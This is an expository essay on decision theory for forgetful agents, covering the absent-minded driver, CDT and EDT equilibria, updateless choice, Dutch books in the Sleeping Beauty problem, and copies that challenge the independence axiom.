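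### What the driver assumes about his other self

Piccione and Rubinstein replied to these proposals in the same journal issue. They weren't surprised that the paradox disappears once somebody adds a specific assumption, but they noted that the experts had added different ones. The assumptions lead to different rules for the driver:

| What the driver assumes when he considers a change | Chance of continuing that he would stick to |
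|---|---|
| It affects this exit only, and thirding is right | 2/3 |
| It affects this exit and any later one, and thirding is right | 4/9 |
| He is at the first exit, and it affects both | 2/3 |
| He made the same change at any earlier exit, and halving is right | 2/3 |
| He made the same change at any earlier exit, and thirding is right | about 0.53 |

Aumann and colleagues had objected that controlling a future exit would take a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what mysterious process convinces the driver that leaving now is "no evidence about future behavior", when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. They object that the decision tree doesn't settle which assumption is correct, and that Aumann and colleagues treat one reading of the tree as the only one. They don't claim that the rival assumption is correct.

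This seems right, and the missing information is about how the driver makes his decisions. If the same software runs at both exits with the same inputs, reasoning that leads it to leave at one will lead it to leave at the other. But a hardware fault that makes it leave at one exit may not affect its choice at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with the game theorist Ken Binmore that the right approach will remain unclear until there are satisfactory algorithmic models of the players.

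### Why optimal plans survive single changes

The driver's 2/3 plan is an example of a general result. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that if a plan is ex ante optimal, an agent that uses thirding can't expect to gain by changing its action at a single decision point while following the plan everywhere else. In the terminology of Tewolde and colleagues, every ex ante optimal plan is a CDT equilibrium.

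The proof compares a single change of action with a small change to the whole plan. Take a plan that sometimes prescribes action a at an information set I, and let a′ be an alternative. For each decision point h in I, let

- P(h) be the probability that the agent reaches h under the plan,
- F be the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of visits to I, and
- U(h, a) be the expected utility of taking a at h and following the plan afterwards.

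Under thirding, the agent at I believes with probability P(h)/F that it is at h. So it expects to gain the following by taking a′ instead of a just this once:

G = Σ (P(h)/F) · [U(h, a′) − U(h, a)].

Now suppose it changes the plan itself, moving a tiny probability ε from a to a′ on every visit to I. The chance that this alters two choices in the same run is of order ε², which is small enough to ignore. The change in the plan's expected utility is then approximately

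ε · Σ P(h) · [U(h, a′) − U(h, a)] = ε · F · G.

If G were positive, a small enough change would improve the plan, so the plan couldn't have been optimal.

For a driver who continues with probability p, F is 1 + p, and the gain from continuing once instead of leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Their product is 4 − 6p, the slope of the plan's value as calculated at the bar. Thirding works here because it weights each decision point by how often the agent reaches it, which is also how often a change of plan takes effect there.

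Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, give an example in which the same relation holds for a bet. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits, and can't tell the exits apart. At each one, somebody offers a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car stays on to the end. The passenger believes there that the chance is 1/3, so a ticket seems to bring an average gain of $3.33. They pass 1.5 exits on average, and 1.5 × 3.33 = 5. Calculated before the trip, a plan of buying at every exit is worth

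½ × (−30) + ¼ × (−60) + ¼ × (200 − 60) = $5.

Before the trip, the chance of reaching the end is 1/4, and a single ticket bought then would lose $5 on average. The passenger should refuse it but plan to buy at the exits.

### The counterpart for evidential decision theory

An agent that follows EDT assumes that if it changes its rule at its present information set, the new rule applies to every visit there, including past ones. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) combines this assumption with halving. It defines an EDT equilibrium as a plan that the agent never expects to improve by changing its rule at just one information set.

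The driver's calculation then becomes very simple. Every drive passes at least one exit, so arriving at one rules nothing out, and under halving each possible drive keeps the probability it had at the bar. A rule of continuing with probability p is therefore worth 4p − 3p² at an exit, exactly as it was at the bar. (The halving driver who wanted to change p to 5/12 kept the beliefs that went with his old plan. This driver lets them change with the rule he is considering.)

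The same reasoning works for any tree. What an agent does at an information set can't affect whether it gets there for the first time. When it learns that it has arrived, it can rule out the runs that never reach the set. The rule it adopts there affects neither which runs these are nor how they end, so the agent ranks the possible rules as it would have at the start, with the rest of the plan fixed. Every ex ante optimal plan is therefore an EDT equilibrium.

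Every EDT equilibrium is in turn a CDT equilibrium. At an EDT equilibrium, no change of rule would help, however small. By the proof above, a profitable single change would imply a profitable small change of rule, so no single change would help either. Tewolde and colleagues credit this chain of results to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's 2022 work.

EDT with halving also handles the driver who can't randomize. He compares always continuing, worth 1, with always leaving, worth 0, and continues. But both results fail if the two decision theories swap belief rules. EDT with thirding leads to the 0.53 in the table, and CDT with halving makes the driver want to continue with certainty. The wrong pairing can also let bookies exploit an agent.

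### Bad plans that pass the test

The theorem doesn't work in reverse. Suppose we change the driver's payoffs:

```
first exit
├─ leave ................ 1
└─ continue
     second exit
     ├─ leave ........... 0
     └─ continue ........ 2
```

The best plan is to continue at both exits, which yields 2. Suppose a driver instead plans to leave at every exit. When he reaches an exit, he knows it is the first, because under his plan he never reaches the second. If he continues just this once, he will leave at the second exit and get 0, so he prefers to leave now and get 1. His plan is therefore a CDT equilibrium, although it yields half as much as the best plan.

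Continuing with probability 1/4 is an even worse equilibrium. A plan of continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p², which has its minimum of 7/8 at p = 1/4. A driver with this plan believes with probability 4/5 that he is at the first exit, and leaving and continuing are both worth 0.8 to him, so he has no reason to change the plan even though it is the worst available. The CDT test only checks whether a small change would raise the plan's value, and the slope is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top.

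If this driver follows EDT, he assumes that if he continues at this exit he will continue at the other, so he compares 2 for continuing with 1 for exiting and switches to continuing. But EDT doesn't link choices at different information sets in this way. If the agent that forgets where it put the key plans to use the left drawer both times, it gets 1 when it could get 2, but changing either choice alone would give it 0. This case has no absentmindedness, and in such cases CDT equilibria and EDT equilibria are the same plans.

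Tewolde and colleagues' main example distinguishes between all three standards. At D, an agent can stop, go left or go right. Going left the first time brings it back to D, where it can't tell that it has been there before. Stopping or going left a second time ends the problem with a utility of 0. Going right leads to E, where the agent chooses x or y without remembering how it got there. Choosing x gives a utility of 5 if it went left and then right, and choosing y gives 1 if it went right immediately. Otherwise, the choice at E gives 0.

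| Plan | Expected utility | CDT equilibrium? | EDT equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at D, x at E | 0 | yes | no |
| Right at D, y at E | 1 | yes | yes |
| Left or right at D with equal probability, x at E | 1.25 | yes | yes |

The agent with the first plan can't reach the 5 by changing one choice, because it needs to go left on one visit to D and right on the next. An EDT agent with the first plan would find the even mixture of left and right at D. But with the second plan, it must change its choices at both D and E to do better.

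Even the forward direction of the theorem assumes that if an agent at one decision point can't rule out being at another, then at the other it can't rule out being at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver for whom this fails, because he would recognize the first exit but at the second couldn't tell which exit he was at. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, studies variants without this assumption and constructs one in which the optimal plan fails the test. Board also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

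### Forgetful players with opponents

When several players randomize separately at each decision, a game may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of plans from which no player gains by changing their own plan. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, an absentminded driver is fleeing from a policeman, who waits either at the first exit or further along the highway. A camera at the second exit guarantees that she is caught if she leaves there. Randomizing at each exit only makes her more likely to leave at the second, so she always does at least as well with a fixed choice. But the policeman's best response to either fixed choice is to wait where it takes her, and then she would want to switch, so the game has no equilibrium.

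Lambert and colleagues extend the modified multiself approach to such games and prove that every finite game then has at least one equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are strange, such as one in the chase where the driver always leaves at the first exit while the policeman waits there. She would escape by continuing at both exits, but continuing only at the first wouldn't save her, because she would then leave at the second, in front of the camera.

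Halpern and Pass instead let players commit to plans before the game starts, and compare only plans that don't rely on information the players will have forgotten. Players may also randomize among plans in advance. The choice of approach sometimes makes no difference. In *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025), a player who has lost track of time must decide whether to accept an offer, and the acceptance rule that is best in advance is also best when the offer arrives. For games in general, *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats Nash equilibrium and the approaches based on CDT and EDT as three separate solution concepts.

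### Following the best plan without re-evaluating it

The driver could also avoid the problem by not re-evaluating his plan at an exit. AI safety researchers have developed this idea since about 2009 under the name "updateless decision theory". An updateless agent asks which plan would have been best before it observed anything, and does what that plan prescribes for its present situation. At an exit, the original driver works out again that 4p − 3p² is highest at p = 2/3, and continues with that probability. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, he always continues. A driver who can't randomize continues as well.

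An updateless driver doesn't need to know how likely he is to be at the first exit, so he can ignore the dispute between thirding and halving. Unlike a resolute chooser, he also doesn't need to remember adopting a plan, as long as he can repeat the calculation and has a fixed rule for breaking ties. But he has to choose the whole plan at once. If the agent with the key worked out each response separately, holding the other fixed, it could still get stuck with the left drawer.

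Updateless choice requires giving up the principle that an agent should always do whatever has the highest expected utility given its current beliefs. It also doesn't prevent every certain loss. Suppose the bookie comes every evening, sells the spaghetti diner a ticket for 98 cents when the dinner is spaghetti, and always pays 11 cents for the later ticket. Before dinner, the best plan is to take both bets, which gains an average of 1.2 cents per evening. An updateless diner who judges plans by what they knew before dinner will follow this plan and lose 87 cents whenever there is spaghetti. To avoid the loss, they would have to judge plans by what they knew when the spaghetti was on the table, which they will have forgotten.

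### What the theorem means for the coherence argument

By the theorem, an agent that combines CDT with thirding and can randomize can carry out the best plan without ever expecting to gain from a departure that its decision theory allows it to consider. An agent that combines EDT with halving can do the same even if it can't randomize. For both kinds of agent, this removes the driver as an apparent counterexample to the idea that an agent can plan well and also maximize expected utility at every step.

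But the CDT calculation gives the driver no reason to prefer the plan, because leaving, continuing and every mixture of the two are each worth 8/5 at an exit. He needs the plan to know that he should continue two-thirds of the time, and to work out his beliefs.

The failure of the converse is more damaging. Under perfect recall, checking a plan one decision at a time is enough to show that the plan is optimal. But a forgetful agent can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, choose correctly at every exit by the standards of CDT, and still get 1 for certain when it could have had 2 for certain, even if no trader exploits it. Pressure to avoid such losses would favor agents that choose whole plans over agents that follow CDT one step at a time, even if both kinds have the same utility function. The theorem also assumes that the agent has a utility function, so it gives no reason to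 expect that a forgetful agent will have one.

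## Sleeping Beauty and bets repeated after forgetting

If a forgetful agent never faces the same decision twice and accepts only bets with an expected gain, it is safe from any loss that is certain from the start. If it might face the same bet several times without knowing how many, its safety depends on how it counts the repetitions. Philosophers have mostly studied this through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to them in 2000.

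Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Elga gives the thirding answer, 1/3. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday look the same to Beauty, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should be 50% confident of heads, because the researchers could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin. So heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday are all equally likely. David Lewis gives the halving answer, 1/2. Beauty was 50% confident of heads on Sunday, and she knew all along that she would wake up at least once, so she learns nothing new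 about the coin by waking.

### From an average loss to a certain one

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that halving exposes an agent to a kind of money pump. In their example, chance picks one of two branches. The first has one decision point, the second has two, and the agent can't tell the three apart. This is Beauty's situation, with heads as the first branch. Suppose that at every waking somebody offers to pay her $1.10 if the coin landed heads, in return for $1 if it landed tails. A halfer expects to gain ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05, so she accepts. But after tails she accepts twice, so her average result is

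½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45.

A thirder expects to lose 30 cents on the same offer and turns it down. As with the passenger's tickets, multiplying this by 1.5, the average number of wakings, gives the expected loss as calculated on Sunday.

The halfer still comes out ahead if the coin lands heads. Christopher Hitchcock made the loss certain in 2004 by adding a bet on Sunday:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
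| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Halfers and thirders agree that the Sunday bet is fair. At each waking, a halfer also considers the second bet fair, so a tiny bonus makes her want it. She then loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

### Counting the second waking

Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that a halfer needn't accept such bets. If she follows EDT, she assumes that after tails she makes the same choice at both wakings, so accepting would cost her $20 after tails, not $10, and she refuses. If she follows CDT, she treats her choice at the other waking as fixed. That choice changes her total by the same amount whether she accepts or refuses now, so she can ignore it and consider only the $10 for the present waking.

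Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, constructs a Dutch book for the opposite pairing, thirding with EDT. The Sunday bet pays 15 on heads and costs 15 on tails. The waking bet costs 20 on heads and pays 5 on tails. After heads Beauty gets 15 − 20, after tails −15 + 5 + 5, and both come to −5. The four kinds of Beauty evaluate the two waking bets as follows:

| Belief and decision theory | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
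|---|---|---|
| Halving, CDT | ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 | −½ × 20 + ½ × 5 = −7.50 |
| Thirding, CDT | ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10 = −3.33 | −⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 5 = −3.33 |
| Halving, EDT | ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 | −½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = −5 |
| Thirding, EDT | ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 20 = −10 | −⅓ × 20 + ⅔ × 10 = 0 |

If Beauty values a bet at zero, she accepts it once the bookmaker adds a small bonus. So the halfer with CDT accepts Hitchcock's Dutch book, the thirder with EDT accepts Briggs's, and the other two refuse both.

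The reason is how often each of them counts the number of wakings. Let Cr(w) be Beauty's degree of belief on Sunday in a possible outcome w of the experiment, N(w) the number of times she wakes in it, and X(w) what the bet pays per waking. Accepting the bet at every waking then changes her expected total, as calculated on Sunday, by

Σ Cr(w) · N(w) · X(w).

A thirder who follows CDT includes the factor N(w) in her beliefs, because thirding gives more weight to outcomes with more wakings. A halfer who follows EDT includes it in the payoffs, because she multiplies each payoff by the number of times she expects to accept. A halfer who follows CDT omits the factor, and a thirder who follows EDT counts it twice.

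Briggs proves that the two pairings that count it once are immune to Dutch books. These pairings extend to repeated bets the safety that forgetful agents have when they never repeat a decision. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin and has no side effects.

The same pairing holds when Briggs considers the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs instead of money. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the squared distance between a degree of belief and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If Beauty believes in heads to degree x, her inaccuracy is (1 − x)² when she wakes after heads and x² each time she wakes after tails. Her expected total is ½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x², which is lowest at x = 1/3. If she instead averages over the wakings that follow each result of the toss, the expected value is ½(1 − x)²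 + ½x², which is lowest at x = 1/2. Briggs argues that a follower of CDT should minimize the total, because having an accurate belief at one waking doesn't cause her to have one at the other. A follower of EDT should minimize the average, because for her an accurate belief now is already evidence of an accurate belief at the other waking, so the total would count it twice.

*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) argues that Beauty should bet by the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the growth rate of her wealth instead of her expected winnings. This also leads to thirder odds. If she stakes the same fraction of her wealth on heads at each waking, she loses twice if the coin lands tails but wins only once if it lands heads, so tails gets twice the weight in the growth calculation.

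### A fair bookmaker

A thirder who follows CDT may seem just as easy to trap. Joseph Halpern proposed a book of this kind. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that pays 15 on heads and costs 15 on tails. On Monday, she takes one that costs 20 on heads and pays 10 on tails, which a thirder considers fair. Together, the two bets lose her 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

This works only if the bookmaker makes no offer on Tuesday. If he makes the same offer then, Beauty collects another 10 after tails and ends up 5 ahead. If she knows that he comes only on Mondays, she can infer from his arrival that it's Monday. Her confidence in heads then rises to 1/2, and she refuses the bet because its expected value is now −5. He can profit only by hiding from her when he makes his offers, and a loss to a better-informed trader doesn't count against her beliefs.

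Hitchcock's solution is for the bookmaker to go through the experiment with Beauty. He sleeps when she sleeps, forgets what she forgets, and makes the same offer whenever they wake. Briggs adds that the important condition is that the bookmaker's offers match what Beauty expects, not that he is ignorant, since an ignorant bookmaker could still deceive her by accident. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, requires that the whole process by which Beauty gets offers use no information that she lacks. If a set of bets meets this condition, Beauty will take the bets even if someone explains the entire scheme to her in advance.

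Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, seriously doubted Hitchcock's Dutch book and constructed another in favor of 1/3. In theirs, the bookmaker tells Beauty that it's Monday before offering the second bet. Lewis thought she should then be 2/3 confident of heads, because learning that it's Monday rules out half of the tails possibilities. With stakes like Hitchcock's, she could pay 15 on Sunday for a ticket worth 30 on tails, and 20 on Monday for a ticket worth 30 on heads. She spends 35 and gets back 30 whichever way the coin lands. Since only one bet comes after she falls asleep, CDT and EDT agree about it, and switching between them doesn't help her.

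But so-called double halfers, unlike Lewis, remain 50% confident of heads after learning that it's Monday, and Conitzer notes that Draper and Pust's Dutch book doesn't work against them. Briggs's version of halving also keeps the probability of heads at 50%. So Draper and Pust's repaired argument refutes only Lewis's version of halving, under both decision theories, while Hitchcock's original refutes every version, but only for followers of CDT.

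### Can a rational person take the losing bet?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz denies that the loss shows irrationality. In the 2008 blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz compares Beauty to a player in a game with two boxes. A coin toss determines whether the boxes contain $60 each or are both empty. You get one box and a stranger gets the other. You keep any money you find in yours, but pay $40 for each empty box that either of you opens. Opening your box raises your expected payoff by $10, whatever the stranger does. But if you both open your boxes, you lose $10 on average, and if neither of you does, you lose nothing.

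Suppose the other player is your clone and will almost certainly do what you do. Under EDT you should leave the box closed, but under CDT you should open it. Schwarz sides with CDT, because nothing you do with your box affects what the clone does with the other one. Beauty faces the same payoffs if each waking bet costs $40 and pays $100 on heads, and her other waking plays the role of the clone. Betting at every waking loses money on average, and adding a Sunday ticket that costs $65 and pays $140 on tails makes her lose $5 for certain. But if she will bet at the other waking anyway, refusing now has an expected loss of $15. Schwarz concludes that a halfer who follows CDT should take the bet and accept the $5 loss.

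*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) also defends halving, but it changes how Beauty decides so that she avoids the loss, whereas the previous defense excuses the loss. It accepts that a halfer who follows CDT takes the losing bets in Hitchcock's Dutch book, but considers CDT the wrong decision theory for this problem.

Schwarz's defense may show that Beauty is rational, but it is less useful for predicting what a system will do under pressure to avoid losses. Beauty can keep her $5 by changing either her beliefs or her decision theory. She also faces no one with different interests, unlike the player who meets a clone, because all the money goes to her.

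### A Dutch book that uses colored rooms

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has exactly the same information at every waking. In Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, she sees a red paper on one day and a blue one on the other, and a second coin decides the order. If she sees red, Briggs's halving rule has her rule out the case where the first coin landed heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely cases remain, and only one of them has heads, so her confidence in heads drops to 1/3. Seeing blue would have lowered it to 1/3 as well. Briggs counts this against halving, since the paper's color is irrelevant to how the first coin landed.

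Conitzer found that EDT also has trouble when Beauty has different information at different wakings. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday's waking. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, Beauty can pay 20 for a ticket that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not a grey one, she can pay 24 for a ticket that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite of Monday's color.

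| Second coin | First ticket | Tickets bought in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | 9 + 9 = +18 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Either it is Monday and the second coin shows grey, it is Monday and the second coin shows opposite, or it is Tuesday after a black Monday and the second coin shows opposite. Halfers and thirders both consider these three cases equally likely, because she wakes twice whatever the coins show. So she is 2/3 confident that the second coin shows opposite. Under CDT the ticket is worth ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2, and she refuses it.

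Under EDT, she also considers what she would do in a black room. White and black are symmetric, so if she buys in a white room, she presumably buys in a black one too. The ticket then seems to be worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4, so she buys it. Before the experiment, though, she would expect buying in both colors to lose 3 on average. Her mistake is to count the black-room purchase only when it wins. It loses when Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and she ruled that case out when she saw a white room.

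Beauty could escape the Dutch book by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. Someone who sees Kim being kind to a person on her left will expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless there is reason to think that left and right matter to her. A brain scan showing that separate regions make Beauty's decisions in white and black rooms would be a reason of this kind. But the book needs to work in only one case, and that can be a case where a scan shows that room color has no influence on her decisions. The book also works if she is only 99% sure that her choices would match.

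The theorem about EDT equilibria avoids this problem by definition, because it assumes that an agent links its choices only within one information set. White and black rooms belong to different information sets, so such an agent would value the ticket at −2 and refuse it. Whether a real EDT-style program would also refuse depends on what it believes about its own code. If its decision procedure ignores room color, it has good evidence that its choices in white and black rooms match.

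Conitzer's Dutch book also works without memory loss. Two Beauties can share an account, with one waking whenever the original would have been in a white room and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. If they think alike and can't communicate, they buy the same tickets and lose the same 2. Conitzer is more cautious about calling this pair irrational, because groups of rational people can do badly together. But in the standard examples, like the prisoner's dilemma, people want different things, while the two Beauties want exactly the same thing.

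### A Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT

Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, constructs a Dutch book against the remaining pairing, CDT with thirding, using a generalized version of Sleeping Beauty. Korzukhin blames CDT for letting outcomes that Beauty knows are impossible influence her decision.

For example, suppose Beauty is certain to wake twice and has to answer yes or no each time. She pays nothing if both answers are no, $1 if both are yes, and $2 if they differ. If she expects to say yes at the other waking, then under CDT saying yes now costs her $1 and saying no costs her $2. So she says yes, and loses a dollar she could have kept. She does this to avoid the $2 penalty, although it can't apply to someone who is certain to give the same answer twice. She is in the same position as the driver who leaves at every exit for a payoff of 1 when continuing twice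 would get him 2. CDT doesn't require this outcome, because if she expected to say no at the other waking, she would say no now.

The penalty for one answer here depends on the other, whereas Briggs's proof covers only bets with a fixed payoff for each outcome of the experiment. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows why this dependence matters. It starts from a game by the philosopher James Shaw in which, Shaw argues, thirders choose wrongly and halfers choose correctly under both decision theories. Conitzer then considers only additive problems, in which each choice contributes its own amount to the total, so coordinating one's choices is no longer a difficulty. In these problems, a thirder who follows CDT always maximizes her overall expected payout, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes fails to. Since the thirder could get zero by refusing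 every bet, no set of additive bets can make her certain to lose, and a fair bookmaker can beat her only with choices that interact.

Korzukhin concludes that Beauty should be a halfer, because Briggs's book guarantees a loss for thirders who follow EDT and Korzukhin's guarantees one for thirders who follow CDT. Korzukhin also concludes that the latter book and Hitchcock's, which guarantees a loss for halfers who follow CDT, together count against CDT whatever Beauty believes. But by the same reasoning, Conitzer's book counts against EDT whatever she believes, so every combination of belief and decision theory is vulnerable to at least one book. We therefore can't find the right belief by elimination unless some of these books count for less than others. Korzukhin's arguably should count for less as an objection to Beauty's beliefs, because failing to coordinate two choices can cost her money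 however accurate her beliefs are.

### Settling the beliefs without bets

Another approach is to work out Beauty's beliefs first and look at bets afterwards. Silvia Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, does this with ordinary conditional probability. The model has four possible situations: heads or tails, on Monday or on Tuesday. In one of them, heads on Tuesday, Beauty is asleep. Let α be her prior probability that it is Monday, given heads. Waking up rules out heads on Tuesday, so afterwards

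P(heads | awake) = (½ × α) / (½ × α + ½) = α / (1 + α).

If α is 1/2, the result is 1/3. If α is 1, which means ignoring heads on Tuesday from the start, the result is 1/2. On this view, thirders and halfers disagree only about a prior probability, and thirders update on evidence in the standard way. That explains why moving from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday doesn't expose thirders to a Dutch book.

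Milano argues that Beauty can assign a probability to a situation in which she is unconscious, just as people who buy travel insurance give some probability to dying in a plane crash, although they could never learn that it had happened. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams, and that her confidence in heads is 1/2 while she does. When she wakes, she learns that this is a day on which the researchers wake her, and her confidence drops below 1/2. Ackermans reaches this result using only principles that Lewis's followers accept, but needs two further assumptions about Beauty's beliefs while dreaming to get exactly 1/3.

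Schwarz still defends halving in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a 2025 blog post. He holds that halving is the most plausible answer if there are genuine norms about how beliefs should develop over time, and that thirding follows if there aren't. In this account, Beauty after tails resembles a person who splits in two, since her Monday and Tuesday beliefs both develop directly from her Sunday beliefs. This seems to have a strange result for Wednesday, when the experiment is over. The drug erases the beliefs of the Monday half, so that half has no successor. Beauty would then have to drop the possibility that it was Monday after tails and become 2/3 confident of heads, when intuitively she should be back at 1/2.

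Schwarz resists this result, since waking up on Wednesday is no surprise, and suggests that the right answer may depend on how Beauty should choose a rule for updating. If she uses EDT, she asks which belief she would like to have on Wednesday and gets 1/2. If she uses CDT, the only equilibrium in a comparable betting problem is 1/2, though Schwarz isn't sure how to derive the answer for beliefs directly. If this is right, Beauty needs a decision theory to choose how to form her beliefs.

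In *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2023), Milano and the game theorist Andrés Perea apply the same kind of updating to the absent-minded driver. They include the possibility that he has already left the highway at the first exit, which he rules out when he sees an exit. With this updating, the driver does best to continue with a probability of about 0.53. They prove that only their solution guarantees immunity from sure loss, and argue that it is time consistent.

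Thirding with EDT gives this figure too, and Briggs's Dutch book guarantees a loss to a Beauty who combines the two. The results don't contradict each other, because Milano and Perea work within their own model of the driver's possible situations, while Briggs's result concerns how Beauty counts repeated bets. But immunity from sure loss is a weak guarantee, since this plan still has a lower expected payoff, calculated at the bar, than the optimal one.

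### What Beauty's bets reveal

Suppose somebody offers Beauty a ticket at each waking that pays $1 on heads. The highest price she should be willing to pay depends on her beliefs, her decision theory and the rules of the bet:

| | Every ticket counts | Only Monday's ticket counts |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, judged on Sunday | 33¢ | 50¢ |
| Thirding, CDT | 33¢ | 50¢ |
| Halving, EDT | 33¢ | 50¢ |
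| Halving, CDT | 50¢ | 67¢ |
| Thirding, EDT | 20¢ | 33¢ |

In the second column, the bookmaker refunds any ticket that Beauty bought on Tuesday. A halfer who follows CDT then thinks she has a 50% chance of winning and only a 25% chance of losing her money, so she pays up to 67 cents. Both a thirder and a halfer could arrive at a price of 33 cents or 50 cents, so an observer can't infer from Beauty's bets how confident she is without knowing her decision theory and how many tickets count.

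It is similarly hard to tell what causes a sure loss. The loss shows that Beauty's beliefs, her way of deciding and the rules of the bet don't fit together, but there are several ways to fix the mismatch, and she needn't have violated any axiom. All four kinds of Beauty have consistent preferences about money and maximize expected utility by their own calculation, yet two of them lose $5 for certain to a fair bookmaker who sells ordinary bets. If Beauty chooses a whole plan on Sunday and sticks to it, none of these bookmakers can guarantee himself a profit, because one of the plans she can choose is to refuse every bet. Like the updateless driver, she can then ignore the dispute between thirding and halving.

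Pressure to avoid losses would therefore act on the prices a forgetful system pays, not directly on its beliefs. Training on bets in which every ticket counts would favor a price of 33 cents whether the system is a thirder with CDT, a halfer with EDT, or one that just follows a plan. The first two could still behave differently later, for instance if the halfer with EDT wakes up in a white room and meets Conitzer's bookmaker.

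## Copies acting in parallel and the independence axiom

A group of copies that want the same thing, like Conitzer's two Beauties, is equivalent to a single forgetful agent, so the results about absentminded agents also apply to copies. But copies seem to pose a problem for the independence axiom, because the probability of being a particular copy doesn't work like the probability that the world is a particular way.

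### Putting the copies into one tree

Suppose somebody runs two copies of a program in identical rooms at the same moment. Each copy presses button 1 or button 2, and their shared account receives $100 if they press different buttons. We can turn this into a decision tree for one agent as follows:

1. Pick either copy and put its decision at the top.
2. Put the other copy's decision below both options, since it acts whatever the first copy does.
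3. Write the shared payoff at the end of each path.
4. Put all the decision points into one information set, because both copies know the same things and neither knows what the other has done.

```
one copy
├─ press 1
│    other copy
│    ├─ press 1 ....... $0
│    └─ press 2 ....... $100
└─ press 2
     other copy
     ├─ press 1 ....... $100
     └─ press 2 ....... $0
```

The tree puts one copy's move first, but the order doesn't matter because neither copy can observe the other's choice. If the program presses 1 with probability p, the copies press different buttons with probability 2p(1−p) in either order. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) represents games in a way that records what information each decision maker has and doesn't need to specify who moves when.

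The order does matter if one copy's choice affects whether the other gets to act. If pressing 1 prevented the other copy from waking up, the other copy's decision would belong only under "press 2". The driver's highway is such a case, since he reaches the second exit only if he continues at the first.

In Isbell's 1957 version, the copies are agents who carry out an organization's instructions, which together form its plan. Piccione and Rubinstein give two reasons why such an organization might behave like a forgetful person. It may have to keep its instructions simple, so that agents in different situations get the same instruction, or its agents may be unable to tell each other what they have seen.

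Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar situation in software, where many users run the same program in different places and no copy can access what the others learn.

The translation works only for copies that share one payoff, and copies with different information need separate information sets.

### The vaccine game

Under the independence axiom, mixing two options with the same third one can't change which of the two you prefer. Wei Dai (2009), in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, points out that this makes sense if the probabilities are about which possible world is actual. Only one world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't affect what you want in this one. But if the probabilities are about which copy you are, the other copy is just as real as you, and what happens to it may well affect what you want for yourself.

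Dai's example is a game in which somebody copies you in your sleep. You and your clone wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the clone. Your goal is for at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. To put numbers on this, suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works, and that each is equally likely to be the one:

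| Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one of you is immune |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | ½ |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | ½ |

You should press C, because it guarantees that you get one of each.

If you treat uncertainty about which copy you are like any other uncertainty, and you have a ½ chance of being the original, each row becomes a lottery over A ("I get vaccine A") and B ("I get vaccine B"). For example, the row where the original gets A and the clone gets B is ½A + ½B. How should you rank A and B themselves?

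- If you prefer A to B, independence says that giving the original A is better than giving it B when the clone gets A. But then you would both have vaccine A, which is worse than having one of each.
- If you prefer B to A, independence says that giving the original B is better than giving it A when the clone gets B. But then you would both have vaccine B.
- If you find A and B equally good, the axioms imply that all mixtures of them are equally good too. But one of each is better than two of the same.

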